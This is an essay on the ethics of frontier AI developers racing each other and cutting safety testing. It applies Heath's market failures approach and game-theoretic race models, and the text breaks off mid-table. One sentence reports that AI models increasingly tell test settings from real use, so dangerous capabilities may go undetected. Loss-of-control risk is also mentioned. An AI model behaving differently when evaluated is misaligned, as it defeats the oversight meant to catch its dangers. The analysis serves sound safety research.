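# Competitive races that erode safety and the limits of permissible business rivalry

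## Competition, market failure and the race to build frontier AI

Business ethics generally permits a firm to court a rival's customers, undercut its prices and even put it out of business. The usual defence is that everyone else benefits from the competition. The same permission applies to frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable AI models. These companies are also in a race, because their reward depends partly on being first and not only on how good their product is. This gives them a reason to cut safety checks short.

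Suppose a developer believes its next model needs three more months of testing, but a rival is about to release a comparable one. If the developer waits, it will lose customers and perhaps investors. No law requires the extra testing. Can the developer permissibly release its model now, and does the answer change if the rival has skipped the same tests?

### Why markets permit what friendship forbids

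It is wrong to spend a year luring away a friend's clients until the friend has no livelihood left, but most people see nothing wrong when one bakery does this to another across the road. The philosopher Joseph Heath explains the difference in *An Adversarial Ethic for Business* (2007) by asking what everyday moral rules are for. He argues that they largely serve to keep people out of situations in which each person does what suits them and all of them end up worse off. His example is the newspaper left on a subway seat. Leaving it there saves each rider a little trouble, but no rider likes a messy carriage, and the rule against littering prevents the mess that would result if everyone did the same.

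Price competition is a collective action problem that is left unsolved on purpose because it benefits buyers and the wider economy. If two sellers charge the same high price and both have unsold stock, either could sell everything by cutting its price a little. The other then has to follow, and the cuts continue until neither has stock left over. Both sellers earn lower profits, but buyers pay less, more mutually beneficial exchanges take place, and everyone else in the economy can judge from the resulting prices how scarce things are. Heath therefore does not want a gas-station owner to apply the golden rule before lowering a price, because doing so would protect him and the station across the street at motorists' expense.

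The permission covers only dealings across a market. Inside a firm, where people depend on one another's good faith, Heath expects the stricter norms of cooperation to hold. Even in the market, Heath broadly accepts the philosopher Arthur Applbaum's view that harm to a competitor counts against an act, though the benefits of the competition as a whole can outweigh it. The market gives businesspeople at best, in Heath's words, "a set of highly specific exemptions from particular moral obligations". Pouryousefi (2023), reviewing Heath's later book *Ethics for Capitalists*, describes the result as a middle course between "anything goes" and "nothing goes".

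### What the market is supposed to deliver

For Heath, the benefit to outsiders that justifies the exemptions is Pareto efficiency. An outcome is Pareto efficient when no change could make someone better off without making someone else worse off. If one hiker has two apples but wants some bread, and another has two rolls but wants some fruit, their lunches are not Pareto efficient, because swapping an apple for a roll would please them both. Once they have made every swap that both of them want, the outcome is efficient. Pareto efficiency does not measure fairness, so an outcome in which one hiker has all the food and wants to keep it is also efficient.

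Perfect competition produces efficient outcomes through prices. No buyer or seller is large enough to move the price, so each takes it as given. Sellers keep producing as long as another unit costs less than the price, and buyers keep buying as long as another unit is worth more to them than the price. When both stop, no buyer values another unit at more than it would cost to make, so no further trade could help one side without hurting the other. Economists have proved a general version of this result, the first theorem of welfare economics. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Markets* (2013) lists the main assumptions: preferences are stable, trades don't affect third parties, everyone has equal and open access to information, and nobody has one-sided bargaining power. It adds that the strict mathematical conditions never hold in practice.

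Externalities violate the assumption about third parties. An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on people outside a transaction and that the price does not reflect. A bar that plays loud music until two in the morning sets drink prices that cover its beer, staff and rent, but not the neighbours' lost sleep. Its drinks are therefore too cheap, and it stays open later than it would if it had to pay for the disturbance.

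Market failure is the wider term, covering any situation in which competition does not lead to an efficient outcome, for instance because of externalities, hidden information or market power. Heath's example of hidden information is the paprika sold in Hungary in 1994, which producers brightened by mixing in powdered old paint, much of it containing lead. Shoppers could not tell, and producers who left the paint out had a duller product, so competition put strong pressure on them to copy the trick. The practice spread so far that it caused an epidemic of lead poisoning, and officials ordered shops to remove all the paprika in the country.

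A rival's lost sales are a harm but not a market failure. Endörfer and Larue (2022), in *What's the Point of Efficiency?*, distinguish harms caused by price changes from harms that prices don't reflect. When blue apples come into fashion and the price of red ones collapses, the grower of red apples loses money, but the market can still be perfectly efficient. The market fails when a factory pollutes and pays its victims nothing. Endörfer and Larue conclude that a theory built on efficiency alone permits too much, because it would accept the price collapse even if, as in their example, the red-apple grower has no savings and starves. Their objection is a reason not to treat efficiency as the whole of business ethics. It matters less for frontier AI, where the rivals are heavily funded companies and the worry is about people who are not competing.

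### The market failures approach

Heath's theory, the market failures approach, follows fairly directly from these ideas. Firms may compete for profit because, under the right conditions, doing so leads to efficient outcomes. Where those conditions do not hold, the justification fails, and a firm may not profit by exploiting the market failure. In *Ethics for Capitalists* (2023), Heath requires the pursuit of profit to be consistent with the purpose of market institutions, which is to promote efficiency in producing and allocating goods and services. Managers need not aim at the public good and may focus on profit, provided that their strategies do not undermine the efficiency that justifies pursuing it.

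Heath's standard requires more than obeying the law. *The Corporation's Place in Society* (Rauterberg, 2016) summarises it as a rule that managers may not exploit a market failure, even to serve their shareholders' interests. The law already forbids many such strategies, but Heath calls it a blunt instrument and gives examples of what it misses. In one, a company labels a food "now fat free" when the food never contained any fat. The label is not strictly false and regulators would struggle to ban it, but Heath considers it unethical because it sells the product only by exploiting shoppers' ignorance. He also condemns lobbying against rules that would correct a market failure, such as the American carmakers' campaign against mandatory seat belts. He presents his demands as an ideal and concedes that competitive pressure would probably stop any corporation from meeting all of them in the near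 term.

Heath lists threats to safety, along with pollution and congestion, among the costs that firms push onto others, so his approach applies to the developer with the unfinished tests. If the developer can release early because it has found a quicker way to test equally well, it is competing in the way markets are meant to encourage. If it releases early by leaving strangers to bear a risk that three more months would have removed, it has only shifted a cost onto them. Heath thinks managers are usually best placed to tell these cases apart. That may be too hopeful for AI, because a developer may not know how much risk it is passing on. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, find that models now more often distinguish test settings from real use, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release.

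### Two developers and a prisoner's dilemma

A developer that accepts all of this must still consider its rival. In the table, each company can either hold back until the tests are done or race. The first number in each cell is the developer's payoff and the second is the rival's. The figures are illustrative and measure only how well each company does by its own standards.

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
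|---|---|---|
| **Developer holds back** | 4, 4 | 0, 5 |
| **Developer races** | 5, 0 | 2, 2 |

If the rival holds back, the developer gets 4 by also holding back and 5 by racing, since racing gives it the market to itself for a while. If the rival races, the developer gets 0 by waiting and 2 by racing. Racing is better in both cases, so the developer does not need to guess what the rival will do. The rival faces the same figures and reasons the same way. Both race and each gets 2, which is Pareto inefficient for the two companies because each could have had 4. This is a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by not cooperating, whatever the other does, though both would prefer joint cooperation.

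The economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, describe the same worry as an obstacle to slowing AI development, because each firm may reason that if it slows down, a rival will press ahead. The worry is greater when the potential gain is so large. According to *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025), firms in ordinary competition over productivity keep roughly proportional positions, whereas the first company to reach advanced AI may capture a decisive advantage. The paper argues that if all the companies slowed down together, they would keep their relative positions and the benefits of AI would still arrive.

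Still, a prisoner's dilemma between rivals is not in itself a reason to object. The two sellers with unsold stock were in one, and nobody should want to help them escape it. Heath describes market competition as an institutionalised collective action problem, which antitrust law stops the competitors from solving among themselves. Two AI companies that would both prefer a payoff of 4 to one of 2 have, on that basis alone, no more grounds for complaint than two gas stations in a price war. Competition should be judged by its effects on people other than the competitors, which is how Heath distinguishes healthy competition from unhealthy.

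The payoffs are also an assumption, and different payoffs produce different games. If each developer would rather hold back alongside its rival than race alone, the two face an assurance problem, in which each will hold back if it is confident the other will too. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) uses a game that differs from the dilemma in another way. In each round, an unsafe player earns 2.4 against a safe opponent and 2 against an unsafe one, while a safe player earns 1 against a safe opponent and 0.6 against an unsafe one. Unsafe play is still the better choice whatever the opponent does, but two unsafe players also earn more than two safe ones, so a single round poses no dilemma. The dilemma comes from the risk of disaster that builds up over the whole race. Two players who are always safe can expect 59 points each. Two who are always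 unsafe can expect 68 points multiplied by their chance of avoiding disaster, which is worse only if the chance of disaster is above about 13 percent.

The threshold depends on the numbers in that design, but in general developers have a reason of their own to want a joint slowdown only to the extent that disaster would hurt them. If most of the damage would fall on other people, both companies may be content to race, and a table of their payoffs will show no problem. Fudenberg and Koh's model also leaves out harm to outsiders, and disaster affects the firms only by ending their profits. They note that restraint would be easier to sustain if the firms took any of society's losses into account.

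### Who is racing, and who is exposed

In late 2026 the strongest public models come from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Meta and Elon Musk's SpaceX are also competing, and the best Chinese developers are some months behind. Fudenberg and Koh record that several leaders of the American companies spoke in favor of a slower pace in September 2026. Bengio and colleagues sort the feared harms into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. Malicious use includes fraud, cyberattacks and help with biological or chemical weapons. In 2025 several companies added safeguards to new models because testing could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. Malfunctions range from unreliability to loss of control, where an AI system operates outside anyone's control. The systemic risks concern jobs and people's ability to make their own decisions. *Prioritization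 of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts, treats the race itself as a risk because haste makes the release of unsafe systems more likely. Many of the people in danger have never bought anything from a frontier developer and do not compete with one. This endangered public therefore cannot respond by cancelling a contract or buying elsewhere.

A developer that says it had to keep up with its rivals conflates two questions. The first is whether a race with these stakes is still the kind of competition that justifies the market's exemptions from ordinary morality. The second is what one company owes the people the race endangers when its rivals refuse to hold back. Answering the first would not settle the second. A developer that has not finished testing its model might agree that the race no longer benefits anyone outside it, but still argue that delaying its own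 release by three months would protect nobody, because a rival's model will be on sale next week anyway.

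## What separates healthy competition from destructive competition

Suppose a random group of people has to run a long-distance race without time to train, and the fastest wins a prize. The person with the best natural build will probably win. If the runners hear about the race a few months ahead, slower ones can improve their chances by training, and faster ones then have to train to stay in front. Once some people train for three hours a day, others have a reason to train for four, and then five. When everyone trains equally hard, the same person wins as before, and all the runners have given up months of evenings.

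Heath uses this example to show that a competition puts competitors in a prisoner's dilemma. Some athletes have noticed this. Heath quotes Robert Frank and Philip Cook's account of the film *Chariots of Fire*, in which British university runners keep to an unspoken limit on their training and pressure an outsider who ignores it. The limit suits the runners, but audiences side with the outsider.

### Who gains from a contest

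Audiences side with him because they benefit from the effort the runners would rather avoid. Olympic athletes might prefer not to devote their whole lives to training, but because they do, spectators see people run faster every few years. Heath thinks society imposes contests on people for the same reason it lets sellers undercut each other. He calls a competition healthy when the benefits to outsiders are greater than the competitors' losses, and unhealthy when they are not.

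A price war usually passes this test. Suppose two bakeries together sell 100 loaves a day at $5 each, and each loaf costs $2 to make. They undercut each other until the price is $3 and they sell 160 loaves. Their joint profit falls by $140, from $300 to $160. Existing buyers save $2 on each of 100 loaves, or $200. The other 60 loaves go to people who would have paid between $3 and $5, say $4 on average, so those buyers gain about $60. Buyers gain about $260 in all, about $120 more than the bakeries lose. This net gain comes from the 60 additional loaves, each of which is worth about $4 to its buyer and costs $2 to make.

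Steroids put the same kind of pressure on athletes as training does. Once one athlete takes them, the others must take them too or give up hope of winning. Heath treats the two differently because training usually makes people healthier, whereas steroids do serious damage in the long run. This is a difference of degree, since some training also injures people. Applying his test therefore requires judging how large the competitors' losses are and whether the spectators' enjoyment justifies them.

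Heath uses the 1994 attack on the figure skater Nancy Kerrigan to show how a healthy competition can degenerate when competitors find ways to win that have nothing to do with the reason for holding it. A man working for associates of her rival Tonya Harding struck Kerrigan, one of the best American skaters at the time, on the leg with a baton. Longer practice gives the audience better skating, but an attack on a rival can bring a skater closer to the medal without improving her skating, and the audience loses one of the people it came to see.

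### When the harm falls on bystanders

In these sporting cases, nearly all the harm falls on the competitors. A dangerous race between companies, however, can benefit the competitors and their customers while hurting other people. Heath's formula compares only the benefits to outsiders with the losses to competitors, so it needs some additions before it can cover such a race. The table applies it to four contests, with made-up numbers for the gains and losses of each group.

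| Contest | Competitors | Spectators | Bystanders | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runners train hard | −10 | +30 | 0 | +20 |
| Runners take steroids | −50 | +30 | 0 | −20 |
| Drivers race through a busy town | −10 | +30 | −40 | −20 |
| Drivers race through a quiet town | −10 | +30 | −15 | +5 |

Taken literally, the formula makes the race through the busy town acceptable, because the spectators gain 30 and the drivers lose only 10. Heath would not accept that result, since he describes the Hungarian paprika makers' contest as a race to the bottom with devastating consequences for society at large. The obvious fix is to subtract outsiders' losses from their gains, which makes the race through the busy town unacceptable.

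The race through the quiet town still passes a test that only adds up gains and losses, even though pedestrians there get hurt for other people's entertainment. With enough spectators, the enjoyment could outweigh any number of injuries. The test therefore also needs a limit on the serious harm that a contest may do to people who have not agreed to take part and who get nothing from it.

The limit on business rivalry cannot rule out all risk, because even a bakery's delivery van might hit someone. Most people accept this risk because they also use the roads and buy the bread, and because speed limits and driving tests keep the danger low. They would have good reason to object if bakeries started racing their vans to deliver first.

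There is also a reason to protect bystanders more strictly than competitors. A bakery was never entitled to keep the customers it loses to a better bakery. But a pedestrian is entitled not to be run over by a delivery van, even if the van belongs to the bakery with the better bread.

### Why motives matter less than rules

Heath argues that competition stays healthy when the rules leave competitors only those ways of winning that also benefit outsiders. He doesn't think excessive greed is what makes it destructive. Athletes in a healthy contest want to win just as badly as athletes in an unhealthy one, and if they cared mainly about what was good for the sport, nobody would need to test them for drugs. In principle, he points out, companies could compete by blowing up each other's factories and hiring assassins to kill each other's chief executives. They normally compete on price and quality,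 largely because the law forbids the alternatives.

Heath goes further and says that there is "nothing intrinsically right or wrong about any particular competitive strategy". That is hard to believe of assassination, which would be wrong even if it improved the market. The claim is more plausible for tactics such as undercutting a rival or poaching its best engineer, where whether they are acceptable depends on their effects when everyone adopts them.

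Rules always have gaps, though. Heath gives the example of asthma inhalers, which some athletes use before an event to improve their performance. Officials allow inhalers because they canneasily tell who has asthma. An athlete who fakes asthma breaks no rule, but Heath says a good sport would not do it, because the ban on performance-enhancing drugs exists to prevent this. He expects managers to show the same restraint.

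A manager then has to work out what the missing rule would have required. The philosopher Wayne Norman suggests looking at how good regulation is justified. He observes that most scholars of business ethics use one set of ideas to explain what firms owe beyond the law, while a very different set goes into deciding how strict the law should be. He proposes using the second set for both. Suppose a factory switches to an unregulated solvent that harms the neighbours in the same way as an older one that the law restricts. The reasons for restricting the old solvent apply equally to the new one, so the factory should restrict its own use of it. Norman sees it as an advantage that this approach separates obligations from charity, such as sponsoring the neighbourhood football team, which no sensible regulator would require.

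The firm has difficulty acting as its own regulator because it has a financial interest in the answer and may lack the information to find it. Endörfer and Larue imagine a firm that can make its product more cheaply by dumping waste into a river, upstream of its own customers. The efficient amount of pollution might not be zero, since those customers also benefit from the lower price. To find the right amount, the firm would have to know how much they mind the pollution and how much they value the saving. Firms can normally learn such things from market prices, but clean water in the river has no price.

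Martin (2012), in *Rivalité et marchés*, a doctoral thesis on the ethics of rivalry, makes a similar objection to Heath's rule that firms should not exploit market failures. Real markets are never perfectly efficient, so a firm that took the rule literally could hardly do anything. Limiting the rule to important failures does not help much, because economists disagree about which those are. For example, a famous theory predicts that bad used cars will drive out good ones because sellers know more than buyers about the cars. Yet a study of used pickup trucks in the United States found them to be as good as other trucks of the same age. A dealer can hardly be sure that the used-car market is failing when economists cannot agree on whether it is.

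This objection is strongest where the damage is small or spread over many firms. But a factory owner can know that waste will poison people downstream without being able to calculate the ideal level of pollution.

### Keeping rivalry inside the market

Martin proposes a different way to set the limits. He calls arrangements such as markets, trials and sports matches adversarial schemes because they work by pitting people against one another. Such a scheme is worth having if its benefits justify its harms and no other arrangement offers a better balance of the two. Heath's formula lacks the second condition. A contest could do more good than harm and still be a poor choice, because a safer version of it, or cooperation, would do better.

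The contained-rivalry requirement allows people in an adversarial scheme to pursue their own aims at their opponents' expense, but only within the scheme. If two boxers meet in the street the day after a fight, neither may hit the other. A hockey player may do things to the other team that he may not do to his own teammates or the crowd. In *The Contained Rivalry Requirement and a 'Triple-Feature' Program for Business Ethics* (2012), Martin divides a firm's obligations the same way, into those towards the people it deals with in the market, those towards people inside the firm, and those towards people outside the market.

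Economists' models of efficient markets assume that firms behave as adversaries towards competitors, suppliers, creditors and customers, but they do not show that anyone benefits when firms behave that way towards regulators or nearby communities. A firm that treats its neighbours as opponents therefore cannot defend itself by pointing to the benefits of competition, because those benefits come from dealings within the market.

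The requirement also applies to how rules are made. Martin says that if a government asks a pharmaceutical company for advice on a law about generic medicines, the company must not use the occasion to hinder its rivals, though it may compete with them under the law.

Where the rules are vague or missing, Martin asks people to imagine that everyone used the same tactic and to consider whether the scheme would still be worth having. In his example, a medical exam fails the bottom two percent of students, and some of the weaker students might tell the stronger ones to go to the wrong room. No rule may forbid this, but if it were common, the exam would no longer pick out competent doctors. Existing rules take priority over this test, and someone who thinks a rule is bad should follow it while trying to get it changed.

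The contained-rivalry requirement shows that a firm may not treat outsiders as opponents but, as Martin acknowledges, it does not establish what the firm owes them instead. If the bakery's van runs someone over, the requirement means the bakery cannot use competition as an excuse, but the reason not to run people over has to come from ordinary morality.

### Consent and high stakes

Applbaum's *Ethics for Adversaries* (1999) is about lawyers, politicians and others whose jobs set them against people. He doubts that competitors can justify much by saying that everyone in a contest has agreed to its rules. In his view, a role does not by itself permit anyone to wrong others. According to Heath, he accepts that some participants consent explicitly by signing a waiver. More often the consent is only implied, and people with no good alternative may expect bad treatment without agreeing to it.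 For example, a used-car dealer is not entitled to lie about a car's defects just because the buyer expects it.

Implied consent is even weaker for people who never went near the showroom than for those who chose to enter it. A pedestrian hit by a racing delivery van has not agreed to that risk, even if everyone in town knows that the bakeries' drivers race.

The philosopher Waheed Hussain was more concerned with the competitors. He objected to institutions that pit people against each other over very important goods, such as a livelihood or medical care. Such a contest gives each person a reason to try to make someone else lose something they badly need. Hussain thought this conflicted with the concern that members of a community should have for one another. His objection does not depend on how much the contest produces, so it could apply to one that easily passed Heath's test.

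The natural response is to lower the stakes without ending the contest. Two people competing for a job have little reason to fear losing if the loser will still have housing and medical care. Hussain's objection also matters less when the competitors are large companies, because an investor losing money in a failed company is very different from a worker losing the means to live.

### Efficient markets and severe harm

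Ann, the starving red-apple grower in Endörfer and Larue's example, is in the worker's position. Endörfer and Larue designed the case to block the usual defence of competition, which is that outsiders gain more than the losers lose. Ann starves because shoppers switch to Bob's blue apples, but those apples cost so much more than hers that the shoppers are no better off and only Bob gains.

A defender of Heath could say that the justification applies to the market as a whole, not to each change in it. A system with freely moving prices benefits most people over time, even if a particular price change benefits only Bob. That may be true, but Ann could fairly ask why she should starve so that other people can get bargains later.

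A better reply relies on the second theorem of welfare economics, which says roughly that, under suitable conditions, a competitive market can reach any efficient outcome if people start with the right resources. The government can therefore let the price of red apples collapse and support Ann through taxes. Endörfer and Larue find this only partly satisfying. Taxing Bob to feed Ann makes Bob worse off, but efficiency was supposed to be attractive because everyone could gain. Bob might even pay more in tax than he earned from the market, and they say Heath would have to show that the gains from trade are large enough to prevent this.

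The reply still seems good enough for Ann, because money can replace what she lost. If it arrives in time, she will not starve, and Bob's reluctance to pay is a weak reason to let her starve. The reply works much less well for a child poisoned by lead in paprika, because government compensation cannot undo the poisoning. Income support can deal with many of the harms from price changes, but physical danger has to be prevented.

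Endörfer and Larue suggest replacing efficiency with a standard that each person affected could reasonably accept. Firms should not discriminate unfairly, and they should not exploit market failures when they can foresee severe burdens on third parties. Smaller failures can be tolerable. For example, workers might reasonably accept some harmless air pollution from a steel mill that offers them good jobs. Oddly, the rule as worded would not help Ann, because her case involved no market failure. It is better suited to bystanders in physical danger. It is also easier to follow than a rule to aim for efficiency, because a firm can often foresee a severe harm even when it cannot calculate the best possible outcome.

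### A drug launched early

Two hypothetical companies are developing nearly identical pills for chronic back pain. The first has planned a two-year trial, but the regulator requires only one year. Such drugs occasionally cause liver damage that does not show up until the second year. If the first company stops its trial after one year, it can launch three months before its rival, which is completing a full two-year trial, and it will probably keep most of the market for years.

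Heath's approach applies the same standard to the drug company as to the AI developer with the unfinished tests. The company may launch early if it has found a blood test that predicts liver damage within six months, but not if it stops looking for the damage. In that case the damage will appear later, in ordinary patients rather than in volunteers whose livers doctors are checking. Those patients cannot tell that a safety check was skipped, just as Hungarian shoppers could not see the lead in their paprika.

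The company could fairly reply that delay also hurts people. If the disease were fatal and had no treatment, a drug that saved 500 lives in the extra year and caused ten deaths from liver failure would be worth releasing early. But these patients have back pain, and a properly tested pill will reach them three months later anyway. The company gains years of sales by being first, while patients gain at most three months of relief. A large reward for a small lead gives the company a reason to take risks that its patients would not choose.

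Regulators require trials because patients and doctors cannot test a drug for themselves. If regulators set the one-year minimum before anyone knew about the late liver damage, that reason now supports a longer trial, and Norman's approach fairly clearly implies that the company should run one.

The contained-rivalry requirement is less useful for these patients than it first appears, because they are customers and so inside the market, where Martin allows firms to bargain hard. They have to rely on his other question, about what would happen if everyone did the same. If every drug company stopped its trials early, none would gain a lead, and doctors would have good reason to distrust every new pill. This leaves open what the first company would owe if its rival had already cut its trial short.

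Endörfer and Larue's rule also counts against the early launch, because the company can foresee severe harm and could avoid it by waiting. But the rule cannot forbid every dangerous drug, since many good medicines injure a few patients. A patient with a fatal illness might reasonably accept an incompletely tested drug if the company were honest about what it did not know. Even a patient with back pain might accept it after a clear warning.

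Now suppose the late side effect is sudden drowsiness, and some of the patients drive. The people they might hit will never see the warning on the packet and get no pain relief from the pill. The company cannot ask for their consent, so it has to make the risk to them acceptably low before it sells the pill.

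## Whether a race that cuts safety still counts as efficient competition

In a race, a company can lose most of the prize through a short delay. The company with the back-pain pill stood to gain years of sales from a three-month lead. In most businesses, a short delay matters much less. A bakery that opens a day late loses a day's sales, and the next morning people choose between it and its rival by price and taste.

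A race also changes where the winner's profit comes from. A bakery that profits by baking better bread gives its new customers better bread. When a company makes a discovery one day before its rival would have, the public gets it one day sooner, but the company may collect the profit for years. Almost all of that profit would otherwise have gone to the rival. Economists call this business stealing, although it is legal. It happens in ordinary competition too, but in a race it can make up nearly all of the reward for going faster.

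### Why patent races run too fast

Suppose two drug companies expect to make the same discovery at about the same time. The first will receive a patent worth $1 billion, and the other will receive nothing. Each can pay $200 million for extra laboratories that would bring its own result forward by a month. If neither pays, each has an even chance of winning and an expected profit of $500 million. If only one pays, it is sure to win and makes $800 million after paying for the laboratories. If one has already paid, the other must pay too or be sure to lose. So both pay, and each again has an even chance. Together they have spent $400 million to get the drug to patients a month earlier, which might be worth only $100 million to those patients.

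Loury (1979) worked out a general version in *Market Structure And Innovation*. In his model, several identical companies each choose how much to spend on research. Spending more makes an early discovery more likely but doesn't guarantee it, and the first to succeed takes the whole prize. A company that spends more lowers its rivals' chances and has no reason to take their loss into account. Each company therefore spends more than would be best for all of them together. Too many companies also enter the race. As their number grows, each one spends less, but the first discovery still comes sooner.

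Dasgupta and Stiglitz (1980), in *Uncertainty, Industrial Structure, and the Speed of R&D*, also found that competition in research can lead to more innovation than is best for society, and that the research may be too fast. They add that companies may take too few risks, meaning the risk that a research project fails. This doesn't contradict the worry about AI, which concerns the risk of harm to the public.

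Whether companies put too much or too little effort into a race depends on how much the loser gets. In *Rent Dissipation in R&D Races*, Doraszelski (2008) modeled two companies competing for the same innovation. If the winner takes everything, each company puts in almost twice the effort that would be best for the two of them. If the loser can copy the innovation immediately and for free, each puts in little more than half the best effort, because it would rather let the other do the work. Doraszelski also cites a study of 17 industrial innovations, which estimated a median return of 56 percent to society and 25 percent to the companies. Much ordinary research therefore benefits the public more than the companies that pay for it, and the public would gain if companies did more of it.

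Frontier AI falls somewhere between these extremes. Being first doesn't earn a developer a patent, rivals copy each other's methods, and customers can switch. But *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) gives several reasons why an early lead might last. A company with more users collects more data for improving its model. A better model helps the company's own programmers build the next one. And customers who have arranged their work around one company's AI find it hard to move to another's.

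### How a race erodes safety

Companies mostly bear the loss themselves when they waste research money, but the public has more reason to worry when they save time by testing less. Choi and colleagues study this choice with a model in which two companies can either release a product now or test it first. The following example uses their model with made-up numbers.

Two companies each have a new AI model with a 20 percent chance of being unsafe. A safe model earns $10 billion a year for a company that has the market to itself. An unsafe one causes a disaster in its first year, costs the company $50 billion in damages and then leaves the market. A year of testing would reveal any danger with certainty. The companies use such similar methods that either both models are safe or neither is. If both companies release at the same time, they split the market and any damages equally. If one releases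 first and its model is safe, it keeps 80 percent of the market after the other arrives. The table shows the expected profit over two years, in billions of dollars, with the company's own profit first.

| | Rival tests first | Rival releases now |
|---|---|---|
| **Company tests first** | 4, 4 | 1.6, 4.4 |
| **Company releases now** | 4.4, 1.6 | 3, 3 |

With damages of $50 billion, a company that releases early expects to lose money in the first year. Releasing now is still the better choice whatever the rival does, because the lead is worth so much in the second year. Both companies therefore release, each expects to earn $3 billion instead of $4 billion, and the public faces a 20 percent chance of a disaster that a year of testing would have prevented.

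Competition does not always have this effect. Choi and colleagues find that when testing reveals little and the two products are very similar, each company may wait for the other to release first so that it can learn from the result. Fewer companies then release early than would be best even for the industry itself.

Customers could discourage early releases by refusing to buy untested models, but they may not be able to tell whether a model had three more months of testing. Even well-informed customers would mainly protect themselves. A car buyer will pay for airbags, but is less likely to pay extra for a bonnet that is safer for pedestrians.

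The damages a company pays are also likely to be much smaller than the harm from a very large disaster, since no company can pay more than it owns. A review of Heath's 2014 book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews quotes his view that if companies bore all the costs they impose on society, they would have no further responsibilities to the environment. Even if that view is right about pollution, a developer cannot bear the full cost of a disaster when that cost is many times what it owns.

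The pressure to cut safety can be greatest on a company that is behind. It will probably lose if it tests as carefully as the leader, so it gives up little by testing less. But according to *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races*, a follower will not compete at all unless it can jump ahead. Skipping safety work may let it do so in a race where that work takes time.

### Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model

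Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, present a simple model of these pressures in which several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a randomly assigned capability and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the AI. The winner's safety level is also the probability that the AI works as intended rather than causing a disaster.

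Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. How it values a rival's success depends on what Armstrong and colleagues call enmity. With no enmity, a team values a rival's success as much as its own. With an enmity of 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. A company that cares only about profit could have an enmity of 1 without hating its rivals, because it would earn nothing in either case.

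When no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself, the solution is short. A team that lowers its safety slightly has a better chance of winning. This matters less if the range of possible capabilities is wide, because luck then decides more of the race. The cost of lowering safety is a greater chance of disaster in the cases where the team would have won anyway. With five teams that is one case in five, so each team has less to lose by taking risks than it would with two. The gain and the cost balance when

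safety = range of capabilities ÷ (enmity × number of teams).

If this is more than 1, the teams choose complete safety. The table gives the chance of disaster when enmity is 1 and capability ranges from 0 to 2, so the luckiest team's advantage over the unluckiest is twice what a team would gain by abandoning all precautions.

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
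| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Every team's capability | 42% | 67% |

The increase from 0 to 60 percent comes entirely from adding teams. Reducing enmity to 0.5 lowers the chance of disaster for five teams that know nothing from 60 to 20 percent.

The race in the model is safest when teams know neither their own capability nor their rivals', because no team then learns that it is weak or that a rival is close. If each team knows only its own capability, less capable teams take more risks because they are otherwise unlikely to win. If every team knows everyone's capability, a leader with a close rival can take few precautions without losing its lead, but one far ahead can be completely safe.

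There are exceptions. When enmity between teams is low and capability matters little, it can be safer for every team to know all the teams' capabilities than for each to know only its own. When capability matters a great deal and each team knows only its own, adding teams can make the race safer, because the winner is less likely to be a weak team taking large risks.

The teams in the model choose only once, whereas real developers watch each other and change course. The model also leaves out the public put at risk and treats a disaster as no worse than a team's own failure. Its percentages therefore describe what the teams would do but don't establish how much risk other people should accept.

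### What newer models add

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, precautions slow a team down but use no resources. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) instead give each company limited resources to divide between speed and safety as it tries to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at a wide range of mental tasks. If the same total resources are spread over more companies, the companies put a larger share into speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to end in disaster.

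In the model, there is also a critical number of companies above which they keep racing even though the expected value of reaching AGI is negative. Suppose a successful AGI is worth $100 billion to the company that builds it, while a disaster would cost every company $200 billion, whoever caused it. If the chance of disaster is 40 percent, the winner has an expected gain of $60 billion and an expected loss of $80 billion, for a net loss of $20 billion. But a company that drops out while its rivals carry on still loses $80 billion on average, with no chance of earning the $100 billion. Dziuda says in the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that companies "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins".

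A company that would be better off if nobody raced can still do better by racing than by staying out while others race. This could explain why some leaders of AI companies warn about disaster while investing billions in the technology that might cause it. Each company is responding sensibly to the others, but that is no evidence that the race benefits anyone, and in this case it does not benefit even the companies.

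Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that taking resources away from developers can make disaster more likely. More resources always bring AGI sooner. When there are few companies, more resources also lower the chance of disaster because the companies can do more safety work, but when there are many companies, more resources raise it. A government that restricted the supply of AI chips would therefore need to know which of these cases applied.

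In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), the economist Li Gan separates two reasons for racing that these models combine. A developer that speeds up may take the prize from its rivals, and it ignores most of the danger it creates for them. In his main scenario, three racing developers take 18 months to go from AI that automates the engineering of AI systems to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. If they chose one pace to maximise their joint profits, they would take 69 months, and the chance of catastrophe would be 6 percent.

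Gan then removes each reason separately. If speed no longer helped a developer win the prize, the chance of catastrophe would fall to 12 percent. If the race continued but each developer took full account of the danger from its own research, the chance would fall to 33 percent. So business stealing makes the danger much worse, largely because developers ignore the danger to others.

Gan took the 75 percent from another group's scenario and set the strength of the contest to produce the racing speed he had assumed, so these percentages are not forecasts. Even the slower pace may not be best for the public, because it maximises the developers' profits without accounting for customers' benefits or outsiders' losses.

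### An early release in numbers

An illustrative example that includes customers and outsiders shows how a race can fail Heath's test. A developer can release its next model six months early by skipping safety work. Customers would gain $20 billion from having it sooner, and $10 billion of profit would move from a rival to the developer. Skipping the work would also add 0.1 percentage points to the chance of a disaster costing $50 trillion, which is an expected loss of $50 billion.

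The developer is worth $1 trillion, all of which it would lose in the disaster, so its own share of the expected loss is $1 billion.

| Effect of releasing early | Developer | Society as a whole |
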